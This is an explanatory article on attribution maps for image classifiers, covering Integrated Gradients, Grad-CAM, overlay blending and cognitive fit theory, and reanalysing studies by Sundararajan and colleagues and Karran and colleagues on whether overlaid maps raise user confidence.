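# Do attribution maps overlaid on the original image raise user confidence in an image classifier more than maps shown separately?

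## Attribution maps, the ways of displaying them, and what user confidence means

An attribution map, or saliency map, marks the parts of an image that contributed to an image classifier's answer. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a model, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis. Software can draw the map over the original image, usually in translucent colour, or show it separately, usually on black. Researchers at HEC Montréal, a business school, compared the two arrangements and found that people reported more confidence in the classifier when they saw the overlay. *Designing for Confidence* (Karran, Demazure and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account. How much weight this finding deserves depends on how the software computes the map, what else is on the screen, and which kind of confidence the researchers asked about.

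### From an image to a map

An image classifier is a program, now usually a deep neural network, that takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each label in a fixed list. The label with the highest score is its answer. In Keras' programming tutorial *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, the network's top answer for the sample photograph is "African_elephant", with a score of about 9.86. Raw scores have no fixed scale, so many classifiers apply the softmax function at the end, which converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Either way, the user gets only a label and a number, and can't tell from them whether the network responded to the trunk and ears or to the dry grass that often surrounds elephants in photographs.

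An attribution map links the classifier's score to places in the image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the network as a function $F$ that turns an image $x$, made of $n$ pixel values $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, into a score between 0 and 1. An attribution is a list of $n$ numbers, each giving one pixel value's contribution to the score. Contributions have to be measured against some alternative, so they also use a baseline image $x'$ that represents having nothing to recognise. For photographs, the baseline is a completely black image.

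The obvious way to get the numbers is to take the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as one pixel changes. This fails when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a toy network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero and the input gets no credit, even though it is the only reason the score is 1 and not 0.

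Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the real image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ in the real image and $x'_i$ is its value in the baseline. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the image fades from black to the real photograph. The fraction under the integral is the gradient for pixel $i$ at point $t$ on this path. In the toy network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. Real software replaces the integral with a sum over small steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps bring the result within 5%. The attributions of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called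 completeness, which programmers can use to check that they took enough steps.

The formula gives each pixel its own score and does not require neighbouring pixels to have similar scores. The resulting map is a scatter of bright dots, which can be very precise. On one retinal scan, the dots gathered on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions. Scores were positive around the rim of each lesion and negative inside it, so a reader could tell that the network was responding to the boundary.

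Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids, or feature maps, and each grid records where in the image some pattern occurs. Early layers pick up edges and textures, while the last ones respond to things like parts of objects. Grad-CAM takes the grids of the last convolutional layer and works out how much each one matters for the label in question:

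$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \qquad\qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In the left-hand formula, $y^c$ is the raw score for label $c$, $A_{ij}^k$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$ of grid $k$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The weight $w_k^c$ is the average effect of grid $k$ on the score. The right-hand formula produces the map $L^c$ by adding the grids together in proportion to their weights and then applying the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero because they probably belong to other labels.

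The map is small. In VGG, a widely used network, the last grids measure 14 by 14 cells, while the usual input image measures 224 by 224 pixels, so each of the 196 numbers covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Software enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which creates gradual transitions between cells and gives the heatmap its smooth, rounded blobs. These heatmaps are good at distinguishing a cat from a dog in the same photograph, which several finer methods of the time were not. But the grid is too coarse to show the cat's stripes, and Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a heatmap on the cat leaves it unclear why the network answered "tiger cat" in particular.

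Precision here means only how finely a map marks the image. A map can single out individual pixels and still misrepresent what the network did. In the HEC Montréal experiments, each drawing style is also tied to one attribution method. Point clouds and outlines around the most important regions come from Integrated Gradients, while heatmaps come from Grad-CAM. Someone who prefers the point cloud to the heatmap may therefore be responding to the dots or to the different places the two methods mark.

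### Overlaid, beside, or one after the other

To lay a heatmap over a photograph, software first turns each score into a colour, typically red for high scores and blue for low ones, and then mixes the two pictures pixel by pixel:

displayed pixel = (1 − *a*) × image pixel + *a* × coloured map pixel

Huamán, in *Adding (blending) two images using OpenCV*, gives this as the general rule for blending two pictures. The number *a* is the opacity of the map, from 0 (only the photograph is visible) to 1 (only the map is visible). The calculation runs separately for red, green and blue, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a grey-brown pixel on an elephant's flank has the values (120, 110, 100) and the map marks it pure red, (255, 0, 0). With *a* = 0.4, the red value becomes 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 255 = 174, the green 0.6 × 110 = 66 and the blue 0.6 × 100 = 60. The pixel appears reddish brown, and the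 skin is still recognisable under the tint.

The overlay also changes another pixel of the same grey-brown where the map's score is zero. The "jet" colour scheme, a common choice for heatmaps, shows zero as dark blue, roughly (0, 0, 128), so the blended pixel becomes (72, 66, 111). A full heatmap overlay therefore recolours the entire photograph, including the parts with a score of zero. The strength of this effect depends on a setting that few users see. The Keras tutorial gives the heatmap a default strength of 0.4, while AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, weights photograph and heatmap equally.

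Point clouds are harder to overlay because thin coloured dots get lost in a colourful photograph. Karran and colleagues drew their green dots and outlines over a greyscale copy of the image, and put only the heatmaps over the colour original. For the separate display, they put each map on a black background. Their papers call the overlay "adjacent" and the map on black "non-adjacent", which is easy to misread because a map right next to the photograph counts as non-adjacent. Some displays fall in between. Sundararajan and colleagues sometimes multiply each pixel of the photograph by its attribution, so the photograph shows through where the scores are high and fades to black elsewhere.

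Users shown an attribution map on a black background may still be able to see the original image. In the online experiment at HEC Montréal, the photograph, map and label shared one screen, so participants could look back and forth. In the laboratory experiment, participants saw the photograph first, then the label, then the map. Those given a map on black had to match it to the photograph from memory, while those given an overlay saw the photograph again. Some of the benefit of an overlay in such a sequence could therefore come from seeing the photograph a second time. One way to test this would be to show another copy of the photograph beside the map on black.

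### Four outcomes that go by the name of confidence

Once a user has seen the photograph, the classifier's label "elephant" and some kind of map, a researcher can measure several things. Studies often treat them as one.

*Confidence in the system* is the user's stated belief that the classifier will be right. In their online experiment, Karran and colleagues asked participants to rate on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with the statement "I am confident that the system will correctly identify the next picture." The classifier had not yet labelled that picture, so participants had to generalise from what they had just seen. In the laboratory version, the researchers asked about the system's ability to classify pictures of similar objects.

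*Decision confidence* is a user's certainty about their own answer. A radiographer can be 90% sure of a fracture and have very little confidence in the software. The two kinds of confidence can move in opposite directions, since a map that exposes a basic mistake by the classifier should lower the user's confidence in it and raise their confidence in a contrary answer.

*Trust scales* are questionnaires, usually with several statements about whether a system is dependable or helpful, and researchers average the responses. Trust in the stricter sense involves some vulnerability for the person who trusts. Karran and colleagues therefore argue that "confidence" is the better word for what they studied, although their abstract reports effects on "Human-AI trust". Given the question they asked, it seems safer to read those effects as effects on confidence.

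*Reliance* is how the user acts on the classifier's answer, whether by accepting it, rejecting it, or abandoning an earlier answer in its favour. Users can rely on a classifier too much and let its errors through, or too little and waste its correct answers. Reported attitudes are a poor guide to this behaviour. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and notes that the maps often raised self-reported trust without improving the joint performance of people and classifiers. In some experiments, participants uncritically accepted wrong answers.

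Higher confidence is therefore good only if it improves calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often the classifier (or their own judgement) is correct. Suppose a classifier labels 76 out of 100 photographs correctly, about the rate Karran and colleagues report for theirs. Suppose also that users put its chance of being right at 75% on average with separate maps and 88% with overlays. Confidence is 13 points higher with overlays but accuracy is the same, so the gap between them has grown from 1 point to 12. Had users started at 62%, the same rise would have taken them to 75% and nearly closed the gap. To judge whether the display helped, we need to know the starting confidence and the classifier's accuracy as well as the rise.

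Average confidence can also mislead because it doesn't show whether users can tell correct classifications from errors. Users who answer "76%" for every photograph are perfectly calibrated overall, but their ratings don't help identify the 24 errors. A useful display would make confidence high where the classifier is right and low where it is wrong. Seven-point agreement scales can be used to check for this difference, but their ratings can't be compared with the 76% because nobody knows what percentage a rating of 5 stands for.

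### Why an overlay might help, and what it covers up

The main theoretical reason to expect overlays to make a difference is cognitive fit theory, which the information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed in 1991. The theory holds that people work faster and more accurately when the format of the information fits the task. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) restates its central distinction between spatial and symbolic tasks. Spatial formats such as graphs and trees suit spatial tasks, which require people to make associations or discover relations in the data. Tables suit symbolic tasks, which require people to extract particular values.

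Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, ran an early test using a year of bank deposits and withdrawals. Finding the month with the largest difference between them is a spatial task, and reporting the amount for a given month is a symbolic one. Participants were faster when the graph or table matched the task. The usual explanation is that a mismatch forces people to convert the information in their heads, which uses up working memory, the small store for what they are currently thinking about. The review *Decision making with visualizations* cites fairly direct support from an experiment with network diagrams by Zhu and Watts. People with less working memory were slower than others when the diagram suited the task badly, but not when it suited the task well.

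When an attribution map is shown on a black background, the user has to find the matching place in the photograph for each bright patch to see what is there. An overlay removes this step by showing each patch directly on the photograph. Judging whether the classifier responded to sensible parts of the image is a spatial task, so the overlay should fit it better.

Karran and colleagues draw their evidence from an experiment with geographical maps. Dennis and Carte (1995) describe its design in an early conference report, *Fitting Graphical DSS to Task Characteristics*. Fifty-six graduate business students used a geographical information system to choose the best site for a fast-food restaurant. The experiment varied both the display and the task. Students saw either a map or a table, and they either could consider each region independently or had to take neighbouring regions into account as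 well. Dennis and Carte randomly assigned students to one of the four combinations, trained them on the system and rewarded good performance. They recorded the quality of the decision, the time it took, the students' confidence in it and their satisfaction with the system.

The journal article *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making* (Dennis and Carte, 1998) reports that people with maps decided faster and more accurately than people with tables when relations between neighbouring areas mattered. When the areas were unrelated, people with maps were still faster but less accurate. A second experiment in the 1995 report, with 63 students, may help to explain these results. Students with the graphical display tended to use less information and were more likely to work from impressions such as "high" than from exact figures.

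This is decent support for cognitive fit theory but rather indirect support for overlays. Karran and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that "adjacent" representations lead to faster and more accurate decisions, but they use the word to describe a display, whereas Dennis and Carte used it to describe tasks involving regions that border each other. The participants chose restaurant sites and did not compare a map laid over a picture with the same map shown separately. One can still argue by analogy, since a regional map, unlike a table, shows data at the locations they describe. But the analogy would also extend to the experiment's other finding, that a display can make people quicker and more often wrong.

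The user's task is also unclear. Most people need only the photograph to decide whether it shows an elephant. A map becomes relevant when they want to know whether the classifier had good reasons, or how it will do next time. Cognitive fit theory gives little guidance on such cases. *Decision making with visualizations* notes that studies have examined fit only for broad categories of task, and that it is unclear how to predict whether a display and a task are aligned outside those categories. Keller and colleagues add that much of the evidence comes from simple exercises in locating and reading off information. Confidence may also rise for reasons unrelated to fit. The same review describes work in which readers judged the scientific reasoning in an article to be better when it came with a brain image than with a bar chart or no figure.

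However, an overlay also hides part of the image, and the blending formula gives a rough estimate of how much. If two neighbouring pixels of the photograph differ by 50 brightness levels and both lie under the same map colour, they differ by only 30 on the screen at *a* = 0.4, and by 25 at *a* = 0.5. An elephant would still be easy to see, but a hairline fracture might be lost. If the software makes important regions more opaque, the loss is greatest in the regions where the user is meant to look.

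*Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) is mostly about rules for drawing attributions, but it also describes a trade-off between overlays and separate maps. An overlay can obscure features of the raw image, while separate pictures lose the correspondence between the explanation and the thing it explains. Sundararajan and colleagues want users to be able to inspect the bare image, either to verify what the map marks or to form a fresh opinion. Karran and colleagues agree that overlays can obscure the image, and count the clear view as an advantage of separate maps. This matters for calibration, because a user who cannot see the evidence clearly is less likely to notice that the classifier is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues mention the possibility of an interactive display that switches between the bare image and the overlay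 on a click, which would avoid most of the trade-off.

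## Ophthalmologists comparing drawings of the same attributions, 2019

In their 2019 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues mainly argue that both the way an attribution map is drawn and the method that computes it affect users. Two drawings of the same scores can give a doctor different ideas of what the network responded to. To study this, they kept the network and the attribution method fixed, changed only the drawing, and asked eye doctors which version they preferred. The trade-off between overlays and separate maps is a fairly small part of the paper.

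Two years earlier, the inventors of Integrated Gradients had been much less concerned about how attributions were drawn. In *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017), a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, they dimmed the unimportant pixels of each photograph and said that other reasonable approaches would probably work just as well. The same year, however, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues found in *SmoothGrad* that the rule for turning scores into colours could greatly change the impression a map gives, and that a few extreme scores could leave it almost entirely black.

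The 2019 paper sets out four principles for a good drawing. *Graphical integrity* means the picture shows the scores in their true proportions, so a pixel with twice the attribution should look twice as bright. *Coverage* means a large share of the important features is visible. *Morphological clarity* means the marked shapes have a clear form and little noise, and *layer separation* means the reader can see both the map and the image. Coverage is new in this paper, while the other three are standard in visualisation or computer vision. A drawing can rarely satisfy all four at once.

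### Brightness and coverage in the fireboat map

The running example is a photograph of a fireboat spraying jets of water. An object recognition network labels it "fireboat", and Integrated Gradients gives each pixel a score. The most obvious way to draw the scores is to give the highest one the full brightness of 255 and scale the rest in proportion. This respects graphical integrity, but the water jets on the left appear bright while the jets on the right and the boat are dark.

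The reason is that the scores have a very long tail. The 500 brightest pixels account for only 7.7% of the total attribution, yet a picture of those 500 alone looks much like the full drawing. The other 92.3% is spread over pixels that are mostly too dark to see. If we add up the scores from the highest down, the pixel that brings the total to 75% of the attribution has about one twenty-fifth of the top score. Its brightness is therefore about 10 out of 255, which looks black on a screen.

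Sundararajan and colleagues fix this by clipping, which means putting a ceiling on the scores before scaling them:

$$\text{brightness} = 255 \times \frac{\min(s, c)}{c}$$

Here $s$ is the pixel's score and $c$ is the ceiling. Setting the ceiling at the 99th percentile lowers the top of the scale from about 25 times the score of the pixel that completes the 75% to about 5 times. That pixel now has a brightness of about 50 and is visible. But the top 1% of pixels all look the same, even though the highest score among them is about five times the lowest.

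The long tail also appears in other photographs and with attribution methods other than Integrated Gradients. Across 63 images and three methods, it took around 150,000 pixels, out of about a million, to cover 80% of the attribution, while the unclipped drawing shows roughly 500.

A clipping setting of "99" can mean different things, so two drawings with the same nominal setting may differ a lot in how much they light up. The 2019 paper describes clipping the top 1% of pixels. The code in A_K_Nain's *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* (2020), which produces the same kind of drawing, clips the highest scores that together make up 1% of the *attribution*. For the fireboat that would be at most 65 pixels, since 500 pixels carry 7.7% of the attribution. The explanation library from Seldon, a software company, also counts by share of attribution and clips the top 2% unless the developer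 changes the setting.

Graphical integrity also requires positive and negative scores to look different. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) explain why in *A Note about*, a reply to Adebayo and colleagues. Adebayo and colleagues had dropped the signs of the scores and found that a trained network's attribution maps hardly changed when they replaced its weights with random numbers, which suggested that the maps reveal very little about the network. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the maps of the trained and the randomised network fell to zero on images of handwritten digits, and parts of a figure "8" flipped from positive to negative.

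They also point out a problem that their own pictures share. If software stretches every map to fill the range from 0 to 255, a map whose scores add up to almost nothing looks as bright as one for a near-certain answer. Users would therefore be wrong to take a bright map as a sign of strong evidence. Printing the label and the classifier's score beside the map, as the 2019 paper recommends, helps prevent this mistake.

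Showing both positive and negative attributions adds clutter, though. The negative pixels in the fireboat map add little because they always sit next to positive ones. This probably happens because the network detects edges and scores the two sides of an edge differently. In other cases, a whole feature can count against the label, which the user should know. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that developers show experts both signs at first and hide the negative ones if they turn out to be mostly redundant.

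### Cleaning up the dots and drawing outlines

A clipped map covers more area but still consists of scattered dots. The researchers give the marked areas a clearer form with two standard image-processing operations, closing and opening. Both combine two steps that slide a small window across the map. *Dilation* replaces each score with the highest score in the window, which thickens bright areas, and *erosion* replaces it with the lowest, which thins them. Closing applies dilation and then erosion to fill small holes. Opening reverses the order, which removes small specks.

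An invented row of fifteen pixels, with a window three pixels wide, shows the effect:

| Step | Scores |
|---|---|
| Original row | 0 0 0 9 0 0 0 8 8 0 8 8 0 0 0 |
| After closing | 0 0 0 9 0 0 0 8 8 8 8 8 0 0 0 |
| After opening as well | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 8 8 8 8 8 0 0 0 |

The last row contains one solid bar and is much easier to read. But the pixel with the highest score is gone, and a pixel that contributed nothing now shows an 8. Opening the row before closing it would have removed everything, because neither pair of 8s is as wide as the window.

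Sundararajan and colleagues recognize that cleaning a map can misrepresent the network, because it might erase a texture that looks like noise but that the network relies on. They still expect cleaner maps to be more useful to a doctor, because people may start to ignore a cluttered one. But a map cleaned so much that it shows only what the doctor already considers important would encourage confirmation bias. They therefore want cleaning to be a separate, adjustable control. Karran and colleagues later made morphological clarity one of the factors in their experiments.

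An overlay can hide parts of the photograph even when its shapes are clean. The maps appear in green over a greyscale copy of the photograph so that their colours do not clash with the photograph's own, but the user then loses the original colours. Each map pixel that clipping makes visible also covers more of the photograph. A separate map would avoid these problems but lose the correspondence with the photograph, and this trade-off motivates the principle of layer separation.

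Their way out, apart from an interactive switch, is to draw only the borders of the important regions:

1. The software turns every nonzero score into a 1 and leaves the rest at 0.
2. It groups neighbouring 1s into connected regions.
3. It adds up the attribution inside each region and keeps the regions with the highest totals.
4. It shaves a thin layer off a copy of each region by erosion and subtracts this smaller copy from the region, so that only the border remains.

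According to the paper's text, the last step subtracts the *opening* of the region. That can't be quite right, because opening a solid shape returns nearly the same shape, so the subtraction would leave little more than its corners. A_K_Nain's code uses erosion instead, which produces a border.

An outline leaves the photograph visible on both sides of a thin line. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, similarly offers contour lines as an alternative to heatmaps, so that users can lay them over other layers without competing colour scales. But an outline doesn't show which scores inside the border are strong and which are weak, and it omits the regions that weren't selected. A_K_Nain's version keeps at most three regions and in effect ranks them by area, because the code replaces the scores with 1s before adding them up. It could therefore drop a small lesion with very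 high scores and keep a large, faint patch.

Developers can now choose between these drawings in ordinary software. Deno's *XPSVisualization* page, which documents part of a Google programming interface, lists settings for the clipping limits, for drawing pixels or outlines, and for placing the map over the original image, a greyscale copy or nothing. A developer switching between an overlay and a separate map could therefore easily change another setting at the same time.

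### The doctors' preferences

The evaluation used photographs of the retina that a network had graded for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to loss of sight. One example in the paper is a severe case with many small bulges in the blood vessels and many spots of bleeding. The unclipped map left out much of this damage, especially at the lower right, and showed another important sign only faintly. The clipped map showed these features more clearly, and both doctors who assessed the image preferred it, though the image turned out to be unrepresentative.

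Two of five board-certified ophthalmologists independently assessed each image. The doctor first graded diabetic retinopathy (DR) from the photograph alone on a five-category scale, or marked the image as ungradeable. The doctor then saw two drawings of the same attributions side by side, in random left-right order, and answered "Which visualization better supports your evaluation of DR in this image?" Doctors could also give reasons, for example that one drawing missed important features or highlighted irrelevant ones.

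Sundararajan and colleagues compared the raw map with a clipped one, meant to improve coverage, on 87 images. The doctors preferred the raw map by about two to one. The raw map missed important features more often, which explains many of the cases in which doctors chose the clipped map. The clipped map highlighted irrelevant features more often. Once a map had covered the important features, the doctors did not find further coverage helpful.

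This is limited evidence against clipping in general, because the settings were much harsher than in the fireboat example. The ceiling was the 95th percentile instead of the 99th, and scores below the 30th percentile were set to zero. The authors conclude that they had probably increased coverage too much, and suggest a slider that would let users adjust it.

On 51 images, the doctors preferred an outlined map to the clipped one, again by about two to one. The outlines nevertheless missed important features more often, perhaps because the cleaning step removed small features before the software drew the borders. Doctors cited missed features in 31 (86%) of the 36 cases in which they did not prefer the outlines. When the outlines missed nothing, the doctors strongly preferred them for their clarity.

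In both comparisons, the doctors chose the drawing that missed more, plausibly because they could find the lesions without help. The researchers had deliberately picked a task in which doctors could readily identify everything relevant to the diagnosis. Extra marks mostly distract such readers, but a less experienced reader might need the marks that the outline leaves out.

The doctors preferred both outlines and raw maps to clipped maps. Their time was limited, so they didn't compare outlines with raw maps, and we don't know whether they would give up a raw map's precise point cloud for an outline. They may have preferred outlines to clipped maps largely because the outlines removed clutter that the harsh clipping had introduced, so this preference is modest support for morphological clarity.

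The paper's error bars must also understate the uncertainty about what ophthalmologists in general prefer, because they are calculated as if every judgement were independent. Two doctors judged each image, which gave 174 judgements in the raw-against-clipped comparison and 102 in the other. But these came from only five people, each of whom presumably had fairly stable tastes, and two doctors looking at the same retina will often react to the same flaw.

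A bigger problem for measuring confidence is that the doctors had already graded the image before they chose a drawing. They were asked which drawing better supported their own evaluation, which favors the drawing that agrees with them. In the severe case, the clipped map also highlights a notch in the image, which is not a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that some makes of camera supplied a disproportionate number of certain cases, and that the network learned to use the notch as a clue. A drawing that left out the notch would look better to a doctor who only wants to grade the retina, but it would hide a reason to doubt the network, and that may be the most important thing on the map for a doctor deciding whether to rely on it.

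The study measured the doctors' preferences but not their confidence in the network or in their own grading. Doctors could easily prefer a drawing that does not give them well-founded confidence. Neither comparison tested an overlay against a map shown separately. The paper's argument that separate pictures lose the correspondence between map and image is reasonable, but the doctors' choices are not evidence for or against it.

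A companion study, *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), did measure confidence. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal images with no help, with the network's predicted grades, or with the grades plus a heatmap. Assistance made the doctors more confident in their own grading, which is different from confidence in the system. It also made them slower, although they sped up with practice. Adding heatmaps to the grades improved accuracy for patients with the disease but reduced it for patients without it, and in most cases the grades alone worked just as well. Marks on a healthy retina may have led some doctors to see disease that wasn't there, and the clipped maps had similarly drawn complaints about irrelevant features. Because the study compared a heatmap with no heatmap, its results cannot separate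 the effect of how a map is drawn from the effect of having one at all.

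## Overlaid against separate maps: the online experiment with 206 people, 2022

Karran and colleagues compared overlays with separate maps, which the ophthalmologists' study had not done. In the first of the two experiments in their 2022 paper, 206 people rated their confidence in an image classifier after seeing attribution maps over the photograph and on a black background. Confidence averaged 5.01 out of 7 with overlays and 4.55 with separate maps. Everyone saw both layouts in three drawing styles, so the experiment also provides evidence about precision, though that evidence is less clear.

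The researchers expected users to be more confident with overlays than with separate maps, and more confident with clean, well-bounded drawings than with cluttered ones. They also expected a clean drawing laid over the photograph to do best, because it would take the least mental effort. Only the first prediction came true.

### The task

Karran and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and accepted only residents of North America to avoid language difficulties. Of the 350 who took part, 206 provided usable data. The researchers dropped anyone who failed one of two attention checks, took the survey more than once or did not submit it correctly. In the attention checks, black squares replaced the pictures. The remaining participants were 38 years old on average, and 123 of them were men. Each received 20 Canadian dollars.

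Excluding 41% of a sample is a lot, but it matters less here than it would in an experiment with separate groups. Everyone who remained saw all six displays, so the exclusions can't have left one display with more trusting people than another. They do affect whom the result applies to, because the people who remained had looked at the pictures with some care, and a distracted user might hardly notice the layout. Sixty-one participants considered themselves experts in AI or data, which would be 30% of the sample if all of them were among the 206. The researchers chose explanations of single images because novices can follow them, but did not check whether experts responded differently.

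The photographs came from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures. The researchers took 100 concepts from a standard set of 260 that psychologists use for picture naming, and found two photographs for each. To avoid disputes over what a picture showed, they used broad categories such as "dog" rather than "golden retriever". They also left out people and anything disturbing. Nine judges, in groups of three, wrote down a name for each picture. The researchers replaced eight pictures that failed this check and had nine new judges name the revised set.

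The classifier was Xception, a convolutional network from Google pretrained on ImageNet. It gave an acceptable label to about 76% of the photographs. The scoring was lenient, since "tiger cat" counted as correct for a cat. Most participants could probably spot the classifier's mistakes without expert knowledge.

Each trial showed a photograph, an attribution map, the classifier's label, and a second photograph of the same kind of object, which the classifier had not yet labelled. Participants rated their agreement with a statement that they were confident the system would correctly identify the second photograph, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

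The map was a point cloud, a heatmap or an outline, shown either over the photograph or on black. Every participant saw all six displays, in a 2 × 3 within-subject design. Each completed 50 trials, including two attention checks, and so rated each display eight times. The displays appeared in random order, and no participant saw the same pair of photographs twice. The researchers also randomised which display went with which object, so one participant might see the elephant under a heatmap while another saw it as green dots on black.

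This randomisation is the best feature of the experiment. A difference between displays can't easily come from one of them getting the easier pictures or the more generous raters. The classifier's mistakes were evenly spread too. Each display collected about 1,259 ratings after a correct label and 350 after a wrong one, so 78% of the labels were correct. (Eight ratings from each of 206 people should give 1,648 per display, so about 2% are missing, without explanation.)

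The rating measures confidence in the system rather narrowly, as a forecast about one picture that the participant can already see. The researchers had run Xception on their photographs, so they presumably knew whether it would label the second elephant correctly. They could have compared each rating with the outcome to find out which layout led to better forecasts, but they report no such comparison. They also paid everyone the same regardless of how good their forecasts were.

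### Half a point on a seven-point scale

Karran and colleagues analysed the ratings with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the average difference between displays with how much that difference varies from person to person. For the layout, F(1, 205) was 246.96, with p below 0.001. Chance alone would typically produce an F value around 1, so there is no serious doubt that these participants gave higher ratings with overlays. The corresponding t value is 15.71, and dividing the gap of 0.46 by it gives a standard error of about 0.03, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 0.40 to 0.52.

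Overlaying the map on the photograph raised average confidence by 0.46 points, almost half the difference between correct and wrong labels. Confidence averaged 5.27 after a correct label and 4.29 after a wrong one, a gap of 0.98. The scale's midpoint is 4, and average confidence was about half a point above it with separate maps and a full point above it with overlays.

 

Users learn something new about the classifier from the label, whereas the layout only rearranges what is already on the screen. Confidence also stayed above the midpoint after a visible mistake. Participants may have reasoned that one error was weak evidence of how the classifier would do on the next picture, or they may have tended to agree with statements in general.

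The published means probably give correct and wrong labels equal weight, although 78% of the labels were correct. The two layout means, 5.01 and 4.55, average 4.78, which is also the unweighted average of the means after correct and wrong labels, 5.27 and 4.29. Statistical software often weights conditions equally when it adjusts for a second variable. With the real proportions, the overall average is about 5.06, so the actual ratings in both layouts were probably about 0.3 higher than the published means. The gap between the layouts should stay about the same, because the mistakes were spread evenly between them.

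To compare an effect across studies, researchers often divide it by a standard deviation. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives a formula for experiments in which the same people see both conditions:

$$d_z = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{15.71}{\sqrt{206}} \approx 1.1$$

The standard deviation behind this figure, about 0.42 points, measures how much the difference in ratings between the layouts varies from person to person. If these differences follow a bell curve, around 86% of participants gave overlays the higher average rating. The figure of 1.1 is approximate because the t value comes from a model that also adjusts for whether the label was correct, not from a plain paired test.

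By the usual rule of thumb, an effect size above 0.8 is large. Lakens warns against applying such benchmarks rigidly. He also notes that this version of the effect size is larger than versions based on the spread between people whenever the two sets of ratings correlate above 0.5. A correlation that high is very likely here, since someone who trusts the classifier with one layout will tend to trust it with the other.

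Calculating the second version requires correcting an apparent slip in the paper. Karran and colleagues report an "SD", or standard deviation, of 0.06 for each of these means. If that were right, nearly all participants would have had an average rating between about 4.9 and 5.1 for overlays. The reported t value is too small for that. If the ratings in each layout had a standard deviation of 0.06, the differences between layouts would have a standard deviation of at most 0.12, and t would be at least 55.

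The 0.06 is almost certainly a standard error, which describes the uncertainty of a mean. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* points out that it can therefore be tiny in a large sample even when people vary a lot. Multiplying 0.06 by the square root of 206 gives a standard deviation between people of about 0.86, so the gap of 0.46 is about half a standard deviation.

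The 1.1 reflects how consistently participants favoured overlays, while the 0.5 shows how far the layout moved them relative to the ordinary differences between people. The smaller figure is fairer to compare with experiments that give each group a different display. The slip could also mislead later reviewers, since anyone who entered 0.06 as the standard deviation would get an effect of nearly 8. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists confusing standard errors with standard deviations among the most common data entry errors.

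### Precision mattered only on black

Averaged over both layouts, confidence was 4.85 with point clouds, 4.77 with heatmaps and 4.73 with outlines. The researchers had predicted the reverse. Based on the idea of morphological clarity from the 2019 paper, they expected the clean outline to produce the highest confidence, because a cluttered point cloud might give users too much to process.

The differences are small, and the one between point clouds and heatmaps is also weakly supported. Karran and colleagues describe their analysis as Bonferroni corrected, meaning it applies a stricter standard to allow for several comparisons. But the p value they report, 0.019, is the uncorrected one for a t value of 2.36. Multiplying it by three, for the three comparisons between styles, gives about 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

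Splitting the results by layout gives a much clearer picture:

| Difference in confidence | Overlaid | Separate | Average of the two | Published overall difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point cloud minus heatmap | −0.024 | 0.191 | 0.084 | 0.08 |
| Point cloud minus outline | 0.009 | 0.223 | 0.116 | 0.12 |
| Heatmap minus outline | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.03 |

The point cloud has an advantage of about 0.2 on a black background and practically none over the photograph, and its overall advantage is the average of the two. Its advantage therefore depends on the background, a statistically significant interaction (F(2, 410) = 6.10, p = 0.003). The advantages on black, 0.191 and 0.223, remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

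The experiment found no difference in confidence between the overlays. Each comparison has a standard error of about 0.05, so the 95% confidence intervals exclude differences larger than about 0.13 points. If precision affects confidence at all when the map is overlaid on an everyday photograph, its effect is less than a third of the effect of the layout.

The published averages and differences also make it possible to work out roughly how each display scored:

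| Style | Overlaid | Separate | Gain from overlaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point cloud | 5.01 | 4.69 | 0.32 |
| Heatmap | 5.03 | 4.50 | 0.53 |
| Outline | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |

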